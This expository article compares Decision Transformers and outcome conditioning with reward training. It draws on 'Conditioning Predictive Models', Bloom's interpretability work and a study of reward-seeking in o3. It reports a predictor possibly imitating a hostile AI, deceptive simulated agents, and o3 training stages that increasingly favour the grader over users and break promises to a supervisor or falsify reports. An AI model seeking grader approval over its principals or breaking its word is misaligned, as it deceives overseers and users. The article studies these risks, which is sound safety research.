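One forum writer gave about a 45% chance that Decision Transformers are a much safer form of trial and error than reinforcement learning. The writer's reason was that they learn to predict low-return behaviour as well as high-return behaviour. A reply objected that if a model accurately simulates a deceptive agent and a program carries out that agent's actions, the harm is the same as if the whole model were deceptive. It added that a simulated agent could act in ways that keep the model simulating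 it.

The argument about incentives is sound for pretraining on a fixed set of text, but it doesn't cover everything that happens later. The Online Decision Transformer acts, and the rewards it earns determine which of its own episodes it will imitate when a high return is requested. Even a pure predictor may behave unexpectedly once people act on its output. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts a fall in share prices, which leads investors to sell and makes prices fall. The original training data neither reward nor discourage choosing predictions that make themselves true, because the model's predictions had no influence on those data.

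### Requests that people would rarely fulfil

Hubinger and colleagues warn mainly about requesting results that people are very unlikely to produce. A requested result is evidence about its cause, just as a request for 5 in the earlier gamble selected lucky gamblers. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 the strongest games came from computers. Similarly, a model asked for an extraordinary piece of research may predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be hostile.

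Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing and faking the requested document, and 1 in a million to people writing the real document this year. Once an operator conditions on the document, the hostile AI is 100 times as likely as a person to have written it. If people instead had a 1% chance of writing the document, a human author would be 100 times as likely as the AI. Conditioning on an unlikely document can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent, because a rough imitation of a manipulative AI could still mislead readers.

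The operator also can't condition directly on a document being correct, only on what it looks like. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the name of a research organisation to the title, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. The longer title changed what the text claimed, but the result doesn't show that the model tried harder to solve the problem.

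"Conditioning Predictive Models" considers several ways to keep a model from predicting what a dangerous AI would write. An operator could describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a very unlikely disaster would itself suggest that something strange had happened. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, though they would have to catch nearly all of it, and an AI could still influence what people write. The simplest remedy is to ask for less, which an operator can do by making increasingly demanding requests and stopping when the results no longer improve, because going further adds risk without adding ability.

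None of these methods safely produces work beyond what any group of people could do. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They think prediction is a simple goal for a network to learn, which makes training less likely to produce an agent that has some other goal and only pretends to predict. Their argument is theoretical and assumes that the model really is a predictor. The warnings apply to models with broad knowledge of the world, not to a Decision Transformer trained only on Hopper, which has no data from which to infer that an AI wrote something.

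### The dispute over human feedback

Forum writers have also debated whether conditioning is safer than RLHF. Supporters of conditioning say that RLHF trains a model to get the highest score it can, even by exploiting raters' mistakes, and makes its answers less varied. They argue that conditioning on a rating people regularly earn should produce more typical answers and exploit the raters less.

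Critics reply that both methods produce a model that gives probabilities for the next token, and that either can exploit a flawed rating. They also point to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to imitate only highly rated answers. Its answers were unusually repetitive, which people first blamed on RLHF, although its training reportedly used no reinforcement learning. The example is imperfect because the model was trained without rating labels. A supporter of conditioning conceded that nobody in the discussion had checked whether training with rating labels preserves more variety in a model's answers.

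The optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty is the exponentially weighted distribution. In the kitchen example with β = 5, an agent trained to that optimum would use the photograph at least 99.8% of the time, as often as the exponentially weighted Decision Transformer. But a developer could instead give a reward of 1 to every episode in the top 5% and 0 to the rest. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimum then approaches the quantilizer, which uses the photograph 0.02% of the time. At the optimum, the safety advantage therefore comes from limiting how much an extreme score counts, which both reward training and conditioning can do.

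Real training may not reach either optimum, so the methods could still differ in practice. Hubinger and colleagues did not settle when RLHF only selects part of the pretrained distribution and when it turns the model into something else.

### What the return token does inside small models

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, looked for the label's effects inside networks small enough to examine in detail. The first was a one-layer Decision Transformer for a grid with moving obstacles, where a collision earns −1 and reaching the goal earns up to 1. The model avoided obstacles and reached the goal when the requested return was 0.9, but avoided the goal and hit obstacles when it was −1.

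Bloom then replaced the output of single components with their average output. With one of the two attention heads averaged this way, the model hit obstacles even when asked for a return of 0.9, and with the other averaged, it could enter the goal from above even when asked for −1. Different parts of the network therefore supported different responses to the requested return. The model matched exact returns poorly, and a request for 0.3 tended to produce something closer to 0.8. Bloom called the analysis a proof of concept, without rigorous evidence for the proposed mechanisms.

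A follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, describes a three-layer model called MemoryDT. In its task, the agent starts beside a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. Bloom trained the model on 24,000 episodes from one reinforcement learning agent, a third of them at that agent's normal level of randomness and the rest at a much higher level.

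When asked for a return of 0.9, MemoryDT went to the matching object, and when asked for 0, it went to the other one. Both choices depend on the first object's identity, so the low request produced a policy that failed reliably instead of acting at random. In one of the four layouts, the model did not clearly favour either direction when asked for 0.9. It turned on the spot until the first object was visible again, then chose correctly. When asked for 0 there, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it already had the information needed to choose correctly. A poor result at one requested return is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

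The label selected between behaviors rather than adjusting them by degree, because the model had not learned that quicker successes earn slightly more. Changing the label also changed what some attention heads attended to, but Bloom had not yet explained the circuits responsible. These experiments support the view that one network can hold policies with opposite aims, but they don't compare the safety of such a network with that of a reward-trained agent. Both networks studied are also far smaller than a language model.

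### Reward training and loyalty to the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward training itself in a much larger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It tests whether reward training teaches a model to seek high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, at the expense of what its users or developers want. The two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people intended, so the team had to make them conflict.

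Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the original model probably tends to follow the grader's preferences over users'.

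The team applied this test to four stages of a single o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. The results changed much less across stages when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later stages hadn't simply become more responsive to invented documents in general.

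Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it had to break the promise to finish the task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
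|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test that tempted the model to falsify reports showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one style choice in short Python problems, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

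The o3 results are good evidence that reward training can make a model more sensitive to what it has learned about its grader. But they come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The team checked several alternative explanations, including that later stages absorb the documents better, and found that none adequately explained the trend.

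The main experiments include no outcome-conditioned model, so they don't show that conditioning would avoid the problem. If a grader gives high scores to broken promises, a model trained on those scores as labels will also break promises when conditioned on a high score. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same pretrained model, with the same tasks and grader, and bring the resulting models to a similar level of ability before applying the document test.
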